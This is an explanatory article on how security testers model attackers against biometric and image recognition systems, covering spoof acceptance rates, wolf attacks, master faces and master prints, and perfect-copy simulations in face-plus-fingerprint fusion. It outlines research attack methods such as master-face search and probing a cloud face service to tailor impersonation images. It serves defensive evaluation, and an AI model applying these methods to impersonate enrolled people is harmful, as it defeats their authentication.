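# Worst-case assumptions and strongest known attacks in security tests of AI recognition systems

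## What counts as the worst case in a test of a recognition system

A recognition system is a device or program that identifies something from a measurement of it. Biometric systems recognise people by their bodies or behaviour, such as their face, fingerprint, iris or voice. Phones use them to unlock the screen, and border posts use them to check travellers against their passports. Image classifiers name the object in a picture. All of these systems make mistakes by accident, but people can also cause mistakes on purpose, for example by holding a photograph of a phone's owner up to its camera. Security testers have to decide which attackers to test a system against, and the same system can look fairly safe or almost defenceless depending on their choice.

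### From a sample to a decision

Hadid, Evans and colleagues (2015), in *Biometrics systems under spoofing attack*, describe the steps common to biometric systems. A sensor captures a sample, such as an image of a face. Software reduces the sample to features, a compact set of numbers that should differ between people but stay stable when one person smiles or stands in different light. A comparator compares these features with a reference stored when the person enrolled and produces a match score that measures their similarity. The system accepts the person if the score clears a threshold and refuses otherwise. In verification, the system compares the sample only with the reference for the person the user claims to be, while in identification it compares the sample with the references for everyone enrolled.

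One person's scores vary from day to day, and strangers sometimes resemble each other, so no threshold perfectly separates the right person's scores from everyone else's. The false reject rate is the share of attempts by the right person that the system refuses. The false accept rate is the share of attempts by the wrong person that it accepts, when that person is not trying to deceive it. Raising the threshold makes false accepts rarer and false rejects more common.

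The false accept rate covers only zero-effort attempts, in which an impostor presents their own face, finger or voice unchanged. In *Better Biometrics in Android P*, Mohan (2018), a Google security engineer, pointed out that the false accept and false reject rates both describe accuracy on random inputs. Neither accounts for an active attacker, so neither is very useful for judging resistance to attack.

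An active attacker can mount a presentation attack by showing the sensor a fake or altered trait, such as a printed photo, a mask or a moulded fingerprint. The spoof acceptance rate is the share of these attacks that the system accepts as the targeted person, and it can be far above the false accept rate at the same threshold. Hadid and colleagues illustrate this with a system that refuses about 6% of genuine attempts and accepts under 10% of zero-effort ones, but accepts over 60% of fakes. In their own experiment, with photos and videos of 50 people, between 40% and 80% of attacks succeeded against a face system with no defence. Checking the texture of the image reduced that to about 5% in most settings, but also turned away 5% of genuine attempts.

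Combining all these errors into one average requires weighting attacks by how often they happen. Chingovska, Anjos and Marcel (2014) observe in *Biometrics Evaluation under Spoofing Attacks* that nobody can know this frequency before a system is in use. The spoof acceptance rate doesn't require it, because it measures the chance that an attack succeeds once somebody attempts one, but the rate still depends on who the attacker is.

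### Threat models and the well-informed attacker

Testers define the worst case with a threat model, which describes the attacker they have in mind. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences for image classifiers and similar systems, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) build the threat model from assumptions about the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. They argue that a claim of security without a threat model is often either impossible or trivial to refute.

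An attacker's usual goal is impersonation, but *Security in biometric systems* (Serratosa, 2020) also describes people who want to avoid recognition, such as a traveller on a police watch list, and people who want to stop the system from working at all. Which error counts as a breach depends on the goal. The traveller succeeds if the system fails to find a match, so the strict threshold that keeps impostors out of a phone would help the traveller.

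An attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box, where they know the system's inner workings, to black-box, where they do not. Attackers also differ in access. Some can only stand in front of the sensor, while others can carry out an injection attack by feeding false data into the system behind it.

The worst case also depends on how many tries the attacker gets. Suppose a system has a false accept rate of 0.1% and an attacker presents the fingers of *n* different strangers, each with an independent chance of a match. The chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ, which is about 0.5% for five tries and 63% for a thousand. A phone that locks after five failures therefore offers much more protection than a system with no limit and the same false accept rate. *Accuracy Limits as a Barrier to Biometric System Security* (2024) separates online attacks, in which the attacker has to send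 guesses to the live system, from offline attacks on a local copy of the database. A lockout on the live system can't interrupt offline guessing. The attack is easier still if the attacker can pass as any enrolled person instead of one chosen person.

The classic answer to how much a tester should assume the attacker knows comes from Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote about military ciphers in 1883. He advised that a cipher system "should be able to be stolen by the enemy without causing trouble", in the translation that Park and Park (2026) quote in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, shortened this to "the enemy knows the system", meaning everything except the key. Carlini and colleagues apply this idea to classifiers, and they accept a secret only if its owner can easily replace it and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the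 system.

A face or fingerprint is hard to keep secret. Chingovska and colleagues note that photographs of users are often online and that people leave fingerprints on cups and door knobs. People also can't replace a fingerprint after it is stolen. A tester who applies Kerckhoffs's principle to biometrics should therefore probably assume that the attacker has a good record of the victim's trait and knows the system's design. *BioDeepHash* (2024), a method for turning biometric samples into protected codes, goes further and adopts the "full disclosure" model of an ISO standard, in which the attacker knows the algorithm, its secrets and the protected records in the database. The attacker still cannot directly obtain some intermediate outputs, because the system discards them after enrolment.

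Serratosa calls secrecy a good complementary measure, arguing that attackers cannot exploit weaknesses in a design they do not know. Park and Park tested this argument with a game-theoretic model in which malicious and well-meaning hackers, equally skilled on average, choose which systems to examine for flaws. A closed system, whose design is secret, costs more to examine. Malicious hackers are more willing to examine it anyway because they tend to gain more from a flaw. Park and Park proved that, with enough hackers, a malicious hacker is more likely to be the first to find the flaw in a closed system than in an open one. The proof assumes that at least some well-meaning hackers can examine open systems at no cost.

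That proof concerns whether to publish a design. Testers have a simpler reason to assume a well-informed attacker, even when the design stays secret. A system that withstands an attacker who knows everything about it will also withstand one who knows less, but a system that withstands a poorly informed attacker may still fail against a better-informed one.

### Three ideas that pass for the worst case

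A threat model still leaves open which attack to run, and here people use "worst case" loosely, for ideas that give different numbers.

A worst-case assumption is that the attacker is as capable as the tester thinks possible, whether or not anyone has built such an attack. Suppose the attacker has a perfect copy of a fingerprint, one that produces exactly the same scores as the real finger. The system would reject the copy as often as it rejects the owner, so the tester can calculate the spoof acceptance rate without making a fake, as 100% minus the false reject rate.

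The strongest known attack is the existing attack with the highest measured success rate against a given system. That rate shows the least that attackers can achieve, and an attack not yet discovered could do better. Carlini and colleagues warn that no attack is strongest against every system, because each attack makes assumptions about its target, and the best attack on one model may do much worse on another. They want testers to run adaptive attacks, which are designed against the particular defence under test.

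Plausible attacks are all the attacks that a realistic attacker of the system could mount, including weak attacks and those nobody has seen yet. The tester has to decide how an attacker would choose from this set before giving it a score.

An invented example shows how far apart the numbers can be. Ten people have enrolled in a system, and testers know of three attacks. Attack A fools the system for people 1 to 4, attack B for people 4 to 6, and attack C for person 7 only. The system's false reject rate is 2%.

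| What the attacker has | Targets who are exposed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Attack C | 7 | 10% |
| Attack B | 4, 5, 6 | 30% |
| Attack A | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 40% |
| A, B and C, free to choose | 1 to 7 | 70% |
| A perfect copy of each trait | all ten | 98% of attempts |

The strongest known attack scores 40%. An attacker who can use whichever of the three attacks works on a given person scores 70%, and the perfect copy scores 98%. All three figures are correct, but a report that called any one of them "the worst case" without saying which case it meant would mislead some readers.

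The 70% figure depends on the threat model, because the attacker must either know in advance which attack works on which victim or have enough tries to find out. With one try and no such knowledge, the best choice is A, which gives 40%. With two tries, the best choice is A and then B, which gives 60%. Three tries are enough to reach the full 70%.

Behind the gap between 40% and 70% is a general inequality. Write *s*(*a*, *t*) for the success of attack *a* on target *t*. Then

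$$\max_a \; \operatorname{mean}_t \; s(a,t) \;\le\; \operatorname{mean}_t \; \max_a \; s(a,t)$$

On the left, the tester averages each attack over all targets and keeps the best average, while on the right, the tester keeps the best attack for each target and then averages. No attack does better on a target than the best attack for that target, so no attack's average, including the highest, can exceed the average on the right. The two sides are equal only when a single attack does at least as well as every other on every target, as would happen here if A also fooled the system for persons 5, 6 and 7.

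Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, define the right-hand quantity for image classifiers as the error rate against an adversary who picks the worst alteration for each image. They consider this a more natural security measure than the average over attacks. In the ten-person example, that average is about 27%, which describes only an attacker who picks a method at random. Carlini and colleagues also recommend reporting success example by example, but add that the score of the strongest single attack is often very close to the per-example figure, so a gap as wide as 40% against 70% should not be taken as typical.

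When the gap is wide, blocking one attack can protect fewer people than its success rate suggests. Suppose the operator blocks attack A completely. A had fooled the system for persons 1 to 4, but only persons 1 to 3 are now safe, because B also works against person 4. An attacker with B and C can still succeed against persons 4 to 7, or 40% of the targets, the same rate the strongest attack achieved before the repair. An operator who had taken that 40% as the whole problem would wrongly believe it solved.

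### Where plausibility ends

Operators should therefore prepare for all plausible attacks, including weak ones. Attack C reaches only one person in ten and would never rank first, but no other attack exposes person 7. The defender has to cover every line of attack while the attacker needs only one, an asymmetry that Pavlovic (2011) calls the Fortification Principle in *Gaming security by obscurity*.

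Designers need to prepare for new attacks as well as those already seen. In *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2017) ask them to simulate the most relevant potential attacks before a system goes into use. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) describe how spammers got around defences built for their earlier attacks. Filters had learned to read the text of emails, so in 2005 spammers began to put the message inside an image. Designers responded with signatures of known spam images and software that extracts text from pictures, and spammers then blurred the images with random noise.

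Nobody can list every plausible attack. *Presentation Attack Detection for Iris Recognition* (2018) judges it virtually impossible to collect a representative sample of even one type of fake, since attackers can prepare it in countless ways. New types also keep appearing. In October 2026, Fitzsimmons and Czajka's *Ghost Attack* described a cheap physical attack on face recognition that was absent from all the existing test collections they surveyed, so a test built from those collections would have missed it. The attack deceived face matchers and two kinds of detector meant to catch fakes, though its success varied by model. They tested it on re-photographed images of 100 people, not on live subjects, so its success at a real checkpoint is less certain.

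Combining known attacks can produce a stronger one. Tramèr and Boneh proved that, for a simple classifier, an attacker who mixes small pixel changes with a slight rotation or shift of the image can do better than one who must choose one or the other for each image. In the ten-person example, persons 8 to 10 withstand A, B and C separately but might not withstand a blend of them. Even the perfect copy may not be the worst case, because a fake tuned to produce high scores might pass more often than the owner does.

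If the list has no natural end, the tester has to set one. Carlini and colleagues want to assume an "infinitely thorough" adversary, who spends whatever time the best attack takes, but only within a threat model with reasonable limits. An attacker who could rewrite the classifier's internal settings would defeat any defence, and the tester would learn nothing. Pavlovic objects to assuming such thoroughness. Pavlovic argues that cryptographers long ago stopped assuming attackers with unlimited computing power, yet still treat the attacker as an all-powerful programmer who will surely find any method that exists. Pavlovic concedes that the continuing success of hackers seems to justify this view. A tester who wants a lower limit can base it on attack potential (a rating of the time, skill, knowledge, access and equipment that an attack needs) or on motive. For example, Carlini and colleagues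 doubt that real attackers have much financial reason to make self-driving cars misread road signs, one of the most popular threats in the research literature.

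## Single inputs that match many enrolled people

The false accept rate measures how often a system accepts an average impostor. An attacker who knows nothing about the victim can beat that average by searching for an input that resembles many people. Une, Otsuka and Imai argued in *Wolf Attack Probability* (2007) that a security test should measure how often the system accepts the best input such a search could find.

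### A maximum in place of an average

Researchers in speaker recognition already used the word "wolf" for a voice that passes easily for other people's. Une and colleagues widened it to any input that a system falsely accepts as a match for more than one enrolled person, including fakes and patterns that resemble no human trait. Their attacker has no record of the victim's trait but knows the matching algorithm completely. The wolf attack probability (WAP) is the success rate of that attacker's best single input against a randomly chosen person. Written beside the false accept rate (FAR), it looks like this:

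$$\mathrm{FAR} = \operatorname{mean}_{s \in S_h} \; \operatorname{mean}_{t \in T_h} \; \Pr[\,s \text{ matches } t\,]$$

$$\mathrm{WAP} = \max_{s \in S_A} \; \operatorname{mean}_{t \in T_h} \; \Pr[\,s \text{ matches } t\,]$$

In both formulas, *t* is a stored reference and *T*ₕ is the set of references from all people. Both average over *t* because neither attacker knows anything about the person being targeted. The false accept rate also averages over the inputs *s*, while the wolf attack probability uses only the input with the highest average. The false accept rate takes its inputs from *S*ₕ, the set of samples from human beings, and the wolf attack probability takes them from *S*_A, the set of everything the system could receive, including artificial objects.

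The wolf attack probability is always at least as high as the false accept rate, because a maximum can't be lower than an average over part of the same set. It can be far higher. If 999 out of 1,000 impostors match nobody and one matches everybody, the false accept rate is only 0.1%, but the wolf attack probability is 100%.

The wolf attack probability (WAP) covers only one input. Une and colleagues proved that an attacker needs at least 1/WAP inputs that together match everyone, because no single input can match a larger share of the population than the WAP. If the WAP is 5%, the attacker needs at least 20 inputs, and more if some of them match the same people.

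### Wolves for fingerprint and finger-vein matchers

Many fingerprint systems compare minutiae, the points where ridges end or split. An earlier team led by Ratha estimated how often a randomly forged print would pass such a matcher. In their model, a minutia can be at any of 400 sites and point in any of four directions. The stored and forged prints each have 40 minutiae, and the system accepts the forgery if at least 25 of them agree in both site and direction. The team put the chance of this at about 2⁻⁸⁰, or one in 10²⁴.

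Une and colleagues placed a minutia at all 400 sites instead. Every site in the stored print then agrees, and each direction has a one-in-four chance of agreeing. The probability of reaching 25 agreements rises to about 2⁻²¹, or one in two million. If the system requires only 10 agreements, the average number expected by chance, the wolf passes about 57% of the time.

Ratha's team had foreseen such inputs and said that a system could easily detect and reject them. Une and colleagues answered that a test should first establish how strong the matching algorithm is by itself. That is reasonable, but the result for the algorithm may not apply to any product that uses it, because a simple cap on the number of minutiae would block this wolf.

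The finger-vein result is more extreme. The algorithm they examined reduces an infrared image of the finger to a grid of 80 by 60 cells and labels each cell as vein, background or ambiguous. It then computes a mismatch ratio by dividing the number of cells where one image has vein and the other has background by the number of vein cells in both images. Ambiguous cells never count as mismatches, so an input made up entirely of them has a mismatch ratio of zero against every person and passes however strict the threshold is. Une and colleagues called such an input a universal wolf. They stressed that they had found it only in the matching algorithm, and they did not know of an object that the camera and image-processing software would turn into such a pattern.

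In *Security evaluation of a finger vein authentication algorithm against wolf attack* (2016), Otsuka, Ohki and colleagues described an attempt to build an artificial finger that would match many people. They stacked orange rubber plates to let through about as much infrared light as a finger does, covered them with thin white plastic, and laid a transparency with a printed pattern on top. They presented this object to an experimental vein reader and compared the captured image with 280 images of 70 real fingers. They set the threshold at the reader's equal error rate, where the false accept and false reject rates were both 1.6%. The artificial finger matched 51.6% of the images, about 32 times the false accept rate.

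The score of 51.6% fell short of 100% because noise and uneven light made the software read some cells as vein or background. This score comes from one physical object, and another could score higher, so the reader's wolf attack probability is at least 51.6%. The figure can't be assumed to hold for commercial products, because the team built the reader themselves and considered its accuracy moderate.

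To defend against wolves, Inuma, Otsuka and Imai (2009) proposed a separate threshold for each input in *A new framework for constructing matching algorithms secure against the wolf attack*. The system estimates how close the input is to the population at large, then sets a threshold strict enough that the input can match no more than a chosen share of people. The all-ambiguous vein pattern, which is equally close to everyone, would match nobody. Inuma and colleagues proved that the method caps the wolf attack probability at the chosen share, provided the designer knows exactly how each input's distances to the population are distributed. In practice the designer has to estimate these distributions, and better estimates take more computing time. The method can also reject genuine users whose samples resemble wolves.

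### Master fingerprints and master faces

A grid of ambiguous cells looks nothing like a finger, but later researchers looked for wolves that resemble an ordinary trait, beginning with fingerprints on phones. A phone's sensor is often too small to capture a whole fingerprint, so the phone stores several partial prints of each finger and accepts a match with any of them. *DeepMasterPrints* (2017) points out that if a user enrolls *n* fingers with *k* partial prints of each, an attacker gets *n* × *k* chances at a match with every touch. Four fingers with ten partial prints each would give 40 chances.

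*A Novel Approach for Partial Fingerprint Identification to Mitigate MasterPrint Generation* (2019) defines a MasterPrint as a partial print that matches more than 4% of the users in a database. It reports that in earlier experiments the five best MasterPrints together matched 26.46% of users in one collection and 65.2% in another. The researchers had made the second collection by cropping full fingerprints into overlapping pieces, which probably inflated the 65.2% figure. The first collection came from a sensor that captures only part of the finger, so it is closer to what a phone records.

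This shortcut does not work for faces, because a camera captures the whole face. The usual method for making a master face starts with an image generator that turns a list of numbers into a realistic portrait. A search program tries many lists, counts how many people in a photo collection each portrait matches, and alters the lists that matched the most people to make the next batch. *Generating Master Faces for Use in Performing Wolf Attacks* (2020) describes doing this in less than a day on an ordinary computer with freely available software.

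Recognition software represents each face as a point in a space with hundreds of dimensions, and two faces match if their points are close enough. The search for master faces works because these points are unevenly spread. Nguyen, Marcel and colleagues (2021) suggested in *Master Face Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* that master faces come from crowded regions, where one point has many neighbours. They also simulated showing master faces to a camera and found that the faces generally still matched several people.

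In 2021 Shmelkin, Friedlander and Wolf reported that one face could match more than 20% of the people in their database when the threshold was set for a false match rate of 1 in 1,000. At that threshold, a typical stranger's face would match about 0.1%. The false match rate is the false accept rate of the comparison alone, excluding attempts where the sensor fails to capture a usable sample.

### How well master faces carry over to other models

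Terhörst, Bierbaum and colleagues (2022), in *On the (Limited) Generalization of MasterFace Attacks*, objected that these experiments had used older recognition models and had mostly tested each master face on the model used to create it. They tested the master face images that two teams had published on six newer models and three larger photo collections. At a false match rate of 1 in 1,000, the master faces matched between 0.01% and 0.31% of people, compared with the 17% to 22% that Shmelkin's team had reported for people left out of the search. Even 0.31% isn't clearly above chance, because many people had several photos in the collections and only one had to match for the person to count. The match scores were also similar to those of ordinary impostors.

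Terhörst and colleagues had changed both the people and the models, so either change could have caused the drop. However, both teams had used large parts of one of the three collections to create their master faces, and the faces did no better there than elsewhere. This suggests that the change of models caused the drop. *Generalized Attacks on Face Verification Systems* (2023) supports this explanation. Its ten attack faces matched about 60% of the 2,500 people used to make them and about 57% of 2,500 others, so changing the people reduced the match rate only slightly.

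This is good evidence that master faces are unlikely to work for an attacker who has to guess which model the target uses, but weaker evidence about the wolf attack probability, which is defined for an attacker who knows the algorithm. Terhörst and colleagues did not create new master faces for the six newer models, and they acknowledged that an attack made for a particular model might still work on that model.

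Later tests on newer models support that caution. In *Pairwise Accuracy Is Not Security*, Nazari searched for nine points in the face space that would together match as many people as possible. For a model called CosFace, the nine points matched 47.2% of the people in a standard collection, although the model judged 99.65% of photo pairs correctly. Nazari then changed only the software that crops and aligns the photos, and repeated the search. Accuracy was nearly the same, at 99.58%, but the new nine points matched only 0.23% of people.

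The threshold mattered almost as much. Nazari aimed for a false accept rate of 0.1%, but none of the candidate thresholds gave exactly that. With the safer alignment software, the nearest stricter threshold gave the 0.23% figure. The nearest looser one had a false accept rate of about 0.3%, and nine points then matched 24.6%. You can therefore learn very little about wolves from a standard accuracy score. The high figures overstate the attacker's success, because Nazari counted matches among the same people used in the search.

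*Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks* (Paik and Hwang, 2026) gave the attacker a realistic way to learn about the target's model. Many organisations rent face recognition from a cloud service such as Amazon Rekognition, and often disclose which one. An attacker can rent the same service, submit pairs of photos and receive a similarity score for each pair. With enough scores, which cost about $100 for Rekognition, the attacker can work out where the model places the faces relative to each other. The scores don't reveal how the whole arrangement is rotated, but this doesn't matter because rotation leaves every distance unchanged. The attacker then finds a set of points that covers as many faces as possible and reconstructs a face image for each point.

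The table gives the share of 10,572 people whom an attacker could impersonate on Rekognition within 30 tries.

| False match rate | Random faces | Master faces made on the attacker's own model | Master faces tailored to Rekognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.29% | 5.03% | 7.44% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.33% | 0.57% | 1.04% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.045% | 0.057% | 0.153% |

Tailoring roughly doubled or tripled the attacker's chances. The middle column shows that these faces also did somewhat better than random ones on a model they were not made for. Master faces made with a better search method may therefore carry over a little to other models, contrary to what the 2022 results suggested.

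The largest gain Paik and Hwang report is a factor of 9.5, from 0.008% to 0.076% of people, which amounts to about ten matched photos at most. They measured it against an openly available model, with five tries and a false match rate of 1 in 100,000. They submitted the images digitally, so they did not test whether a printed picture or a mask would get past a camera and its checks for fakes.

### Large databases and unlimited tries

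All these percentages are chances of matching one randomly chosen person. In identification any enrolled person will do, so small chances add up across people just as they do across repeated tries. With a false match rate of *f*, *N* enrolled people and independent comparisons, the chance of at least one match per try is

$$1 - (1 - f)^N$$

If the false match rate is 1 in 100,000 and 10,000 people are enrolled, a stranger who makes no effort to fool the system has a probability of 1 − 0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 9.5%, of matching at least one of them. With seven such strangers, the probability that at least one matches someone is slightly over 50%.

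Real comparisons are not fully independent, since someone who resembles one enrolled person may well resemble others. *Accuracy Limits as a Barrier to Biometric System Security* gives bounds that hold however dependent the comparisons are. In this example, the chance per try is at least *f* (0.001%) and at most *N* × *f* (10%), so the figure calculated by assuming independence is close to the worst possible.

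Wolves make a large database even more dangerous. Paik and Hwang apply the same formula with the success rate of their master faces in place of *f*. With the values in the middle row of the table and 100 people enrolled in a building, an attacker would get in about 28% of the time with thirty random faces and about 65% with thirty tailored master faces.

The definition of the wolf attack probability allows a single try. Some analyses assume unlimited tries, and then almost any system eventually fails. Durbet, Grollemund and Thiry-Atighehchi (2023), in *Untargeted Near-collision Attacks on Biometrics*, note that their attack on arbitrary enrolled users requires no flaw in the system except that it accepts many guesses. *Accuracy Limits* defends the assumption as a way to expose weaknesses even where a real system would limit attempts. The assumption is reasonable for offline guessing against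 a stolen database. It can also fit a live identification system, which may have no limit on attempts because the attacker never names an account that the system could lock.

Limiting the number of attempts on each account can also fail to stop an attacker who targets many accounts. An attacker can present one face to 10,000 accounts, once each, and have the same 9.5% chance of getting into at least one without triggering a lockout. *Accuracy Limits* compares this to password spraying, in which an attacker tries one common password on many accounts.

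The assumption is too harsh when a system checks each input against one person, locks after a few failures and keeps its stored references out of the attacker's reach, as a phone is meant to do. With a false match rate of 1 in 100,000, five random tries against one person succeed about 0.005% of the time. The master faces in Paik and Hwang's most successful test would raise that rate, but it would stay below 0.1%. A designer who assumed unlimited tries would demand a far lower false match rate. *Accuracy Limits* calculates that a database of only ten people would need a rate of about 10⁻³⁵ to meet the security standard expected of cryptographic keys. No experiment could confirm that rate, because pairing everyone on Earth with everyone else would yield only about 3 × 10¹⁹ comparisons.

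## Face and fingerprint systems tested against a perfect copy

In a wolf attack, the attacker has no record of the victim's trait. From 2009, researchers assumed the opposite extreme, an attacker with a perfect copy of the trait, when they tested systems that check more than one trait, usually a face and a fingerprint. They wanted to know whether an attacker who has copied one trait must also copy the other.

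### How a system combines two scores

A two-trait system has a separate matcher for each trait. It rescales the face score *s*₁ and the fingerprint score *s*₂ to run from 0 to 1, combines them into a single number (score fusion), and compares that number with a threshold. The simplest fusion rules add or multiply the two scores. A weighted sum gives more weight to the more reliable matcher.

The likelihood ratio uses more information. The designer collects scores from genuine users and from impostors, works out how common each score is in either group, and fuses the scores like this:

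$$f(s_1, s_2) = \frac{p(s_1 \mid G)}{p(s_1 \mid I)} \times \frac{p(s_2 \mid G)}{p(s_2 \mid I)}$$

*G* stands for genuine users and *I* for impostors. The first fraction is above 1 when the face score is more typical of genuine users than of impostors. Multiplying the fractions assumes that face and fingerprint scores are independent within each group. Akhtar, Fumera and colleagues point out in *Robustness Analysis of Likelihood Ratio Score Fusion Rule for Multimodal Biometric Systems* that if the designer knows the distributions exactly, no other rule refuses fewer genuine users at the same false accept rate.

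Two-trait systems make fewer accidental errors than one-trait systems. Rodrigues, Kamat and Govindaraju (2010), in *Evaluation of biometric spoofing in a multimodal system*, argue that a second trait also gives an intruder a second place to attack, and that breaking one matcher may be enough. They describe the common belief that two-trait systems are harder to attack because an intruder would have to break every matcher.

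Faking one trait may be enough because fusion lets a good score on one trait make up for a bad score on the other. That helps an honest user with a wet finger, but it also helps an attacker. If an attacker presents a fake fingerprint that scores 0.9 and their own face, which scores 0.2, the sum is 1.1, which clears a threshold of 1.

The likelihood ratio can do even worse. Suppose a fingerprint score of 0.9 is 10,000 times as common among genuine users as among impostors, while a face score of 0.2 is 50 times as common among impostors as among genuine users. The fused score is 10,000 ÷ 50 = 200, which strongly favours acceptance. The ratio of 10,000 is correct for impostors who present their own fingers, but far too high for someone presenting a good fake. A rule that is optimal against zero-effort attempts can therefore be a poor defence against presentation attacks.

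### Simulating a fake without making one

In 2009 Rodrigues, Ling and Govindaraju examined this weakness in *Robustness of multimodal biometric fusion methods against spoof attacks*. They assumed that scores from fakes, *F*, follow exactly the same distribution as scores from genuine users:

$$p(s \mid F) = p(s \mid G)$$

When a system uses one trait, the spoof acceptance rate follows directly from the false reject rate, but when it uses two and only one is faked, the tester has to simulate the attack. The tester takes a recorded impostor attempt, keeps its face score, and replaces its fingerprint score with one drawn at random from the genuine fingerprint scores. The next step is to fuse the two scores and check the result against the threshold. The tester repeats this for many attempts.

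Akhtar and colleagues report that, in the 2009 simulations, a perfect copy of just the fingerprint greatly raised the share of impostors accepted under both the weighted sum and the likelihood ratio. In the 2010 study, faking either the face or the fingerprint had the same effect.

The assumption was attractive because testers did not have to make fakes. Designers already have genuine and impostor scores from their accuracy tests, whereas casting fake fingers takes a long time and the result depends on the maker's skill. Public collections of fakes were little help because, as Akhtar and colleagues note, most did not record whose finger each fake copied, so testers could not compute the match score between a fake and its victim.

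Rodrigues and colleagues also built the assumption of a perfect copy into a new fusion rule, an extended likelihood ratio. It treats impostors as a mixture of people who present their own traits and people who present successful fakes. The designer must supply the share of impostors who attempt an attack and, for each matcher, the chance that a fake fails. The 2009 experiments set the share at 1% and the chance of failure at 0.3 for faces and 0.7 for fingerprints.

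With these values, about 0.13% of impostor attempts combine a successful fake fingerprint with an ordinary impostor's face score. This small share matters because impostors otherwise very rarely get such high fingerprint scores. In the example above, the extended rule lowers the fused score from 200 to about 14, so a moderately strict threshold would now stop the attacker.

In the doctoral thesis *Security of Multimodal Biometric Systems against Spoof Attacks* (2012), Akhtar objects that designers cannot estimate these values from training data and can only guess them. In *Assessment of Biometric Robustness Against Spoof Attacks*, Rodrigues and Govindaraju acknowledged that testers had so far either rated a matcher's resistance subjectively, for example as low, medium or high, or measured it with actual fakes.

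### The Cagliari tests with real fakes

Biggio, Fumera and colleagues at the University of Cagliari in Italy tested the perfect-copy assumption against actual fake faces and fingerprints in *Security evaluation of biometric authentication systems under real spoofing attacks* (2012). The thesis by Akhtar, a member of the group, gives detailed figures.

Researchers made fake fingerprints from silicone, latex, gelatin and alginate, a moulding material. The owner of each finger pressed it into a soft mould, which the researchers then filled with one of these materials. The owner's cooperation gave the attacker an advantage, since a real attacker would usually have to work from a print left on a surface. The silicone set covered 142 fingers, and each of the other sets covered 80.

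The face attacks used three kinds of photo. The first was taken under conditions similar to those of a normal login and shown to the camera on a laptop screen. The second, also shown on a screen, came from the victim's personal collection and was much like one an attacker might find on a social network. The third was a printed photo from a public test collection.

The fingerprint matcher, Bozorth3, compared minutiae. The face matcher, Elastic Bunch Graph Matching, compared features around landmarks such as the eyes and nose. No collection held faces and fingerprints from the same people, so the group randomly paired one person's face with another person's fingerprints. They repeated each experiment 25 times with different pairings and divisions into training and test data.

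The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded when the attacker faked only one trait. The group had set each threshold to accept 1% of zero-effort attempts.

| Fake presented | Sum, real fake | Sum, perfect copy | Likelihood ratio, real fake | Likelihood ratio, perfect copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latex fingerprint | 28.4% | 69.0% | 64.9% | 95.2% |
| Silicone fingerprint | 2.3% | 42.4% | 21.3% | 96.8% |
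| Face photo taken under login conditions | 15.6% | 20.5% | 1.2% | 1.4% |
| Personal face photo | 1.7% | 21.5% | 1.0% | 1.4% |

These results confirm that faking one trait can be enough to fool a system that checks both face and fingerprint. Under the likelihood ratio, a latex fingerprint raised the attacker's chance of success from about 1% to 65%. Faking the face as well raised it only to 66%.

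The assumption of a perfect copy can also overstate the danger. For silicone fingerprints and the sum rule, the predicted success rate was almost 19 times the real one. Akhtar attributes the gap to flaws in the fakes, which did not reproduce every minutia.

Photos taken under login conditions were much closer to perfect copies than personal photos were. Displaying a photo on a screen added no flaw that affected the face matcher, and the scores nearly matched genuine ones. Personal photos did worse because they differed more from the images stored at enrolment. The sum column shows this difference best, because the likelihood ratio gave the weak face matcher so little influence that even a perfect copy of the face barely raised the attacker's chances.

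The sum rule looks safer against fake fingers, but at these thresholds it refused many more genuine attempts. It refused 17% in the latex experiments and 29% in the silicone experiments, while the likelihood ratio refused about 5% and 2%.

The extended likelihood ratio brought little benefit. At a stricter threshold, which let through 0.1% of zero-effort attempts, it accepted 9.6% of the silicone fingerprints, while the ordinary version accepted 10.0%. It also refused 8.3% of genuine attempts, compared with 4.6% for the ordinary version. Akhtar blamed the extended version's poor results on the perfect-copy assumption, and Biggio and colleagues concluded that the assumption "can be too pessimistic".

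Akhtar found that an attacker with imperfect fakes of both traits was less likely to fool the combined system than either matcher alone, so a second trait still offered some protection. That may not hold everywhere. *Possibility of spoof attack against robustness of multibiometric authentication systems* (2011) simulated scores ranging from ordinary to completely faked and found that a combined system was not always more robust than a single matcher.

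### A model of imperfect fakes

A wrong assumption about fakes can weaken a defence as well as distort a test. In *Multimodal Anti-spoofing in Biometric Recognition Systems*, Fumera, Marcialis and colleagues (2014) observe that defences for multi-trait systems were mainly fusion rules built on such assumptions. Their group at Cagliari therefore looked for a more realistic way to simulate fakes.

Biggio, Fumera and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical Meta-Analysis of Presentation Attacks for Secure Multibiometric Systems*, started from an observation about their earlier data. Scores from fakes always lay somewhere between those of impostors and those of genuine users. They modelled a fake's score as a blend of the two:

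$$S^F = \alpha\, S^G + (1 - \alpha)\, S^I$$

To simulate one fake, the tester draws a genuine score *S*ᴳ and an impostor score *S*ᴵ at random and takes their weighted average, with weight α on the genuine score and 1 − α on the impostor score. If the genuine score is 0.8, the impostor score is 0.1 and α is 0.4, the fake scores 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.38. Setting α to 1 for every fake gives the perfect-copy assumption, and setting it to 0 gives a zero-effort attempt.

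An earlier version of the model used the same α for every fake in an attack, so it could not reproduce the scores of fake fingerprints, most of which scored low while a few scored very high. The new version draws a separate α for each fake from a Beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1 and whose shape depends on its mean and standard deviation.

Testers can calculate both values from a sample of real fakes. In these formulas, μ is a mean, σ is a standard deviation, and the subscripts *F*, *G* and *I* refer to the scores of fakes, genuine users and impostors:

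$$\mu_\alpha = \frac{\mu_F - \mu_I}{\mu_G - \mu_I}$$

$$\sigma_\alpha^2 = \frac{\sigma_F^2 - \mu_\alpha^2 \sigma_G^2 - (1-\mu_\alpha)^2 \sigma_I^2}{\sigma_G^2 + \sigma_I^2 + (\mu_G - \mu_I)^2}$$

The first formula measures how far the average fake's score has moved from the average impostor's score towards the average genuine user's. The numerator of the second is the spread in the fakes' scores minus the part that would remain if every fake had the same α. In the model, the rest comes from differences in quality between fakes.

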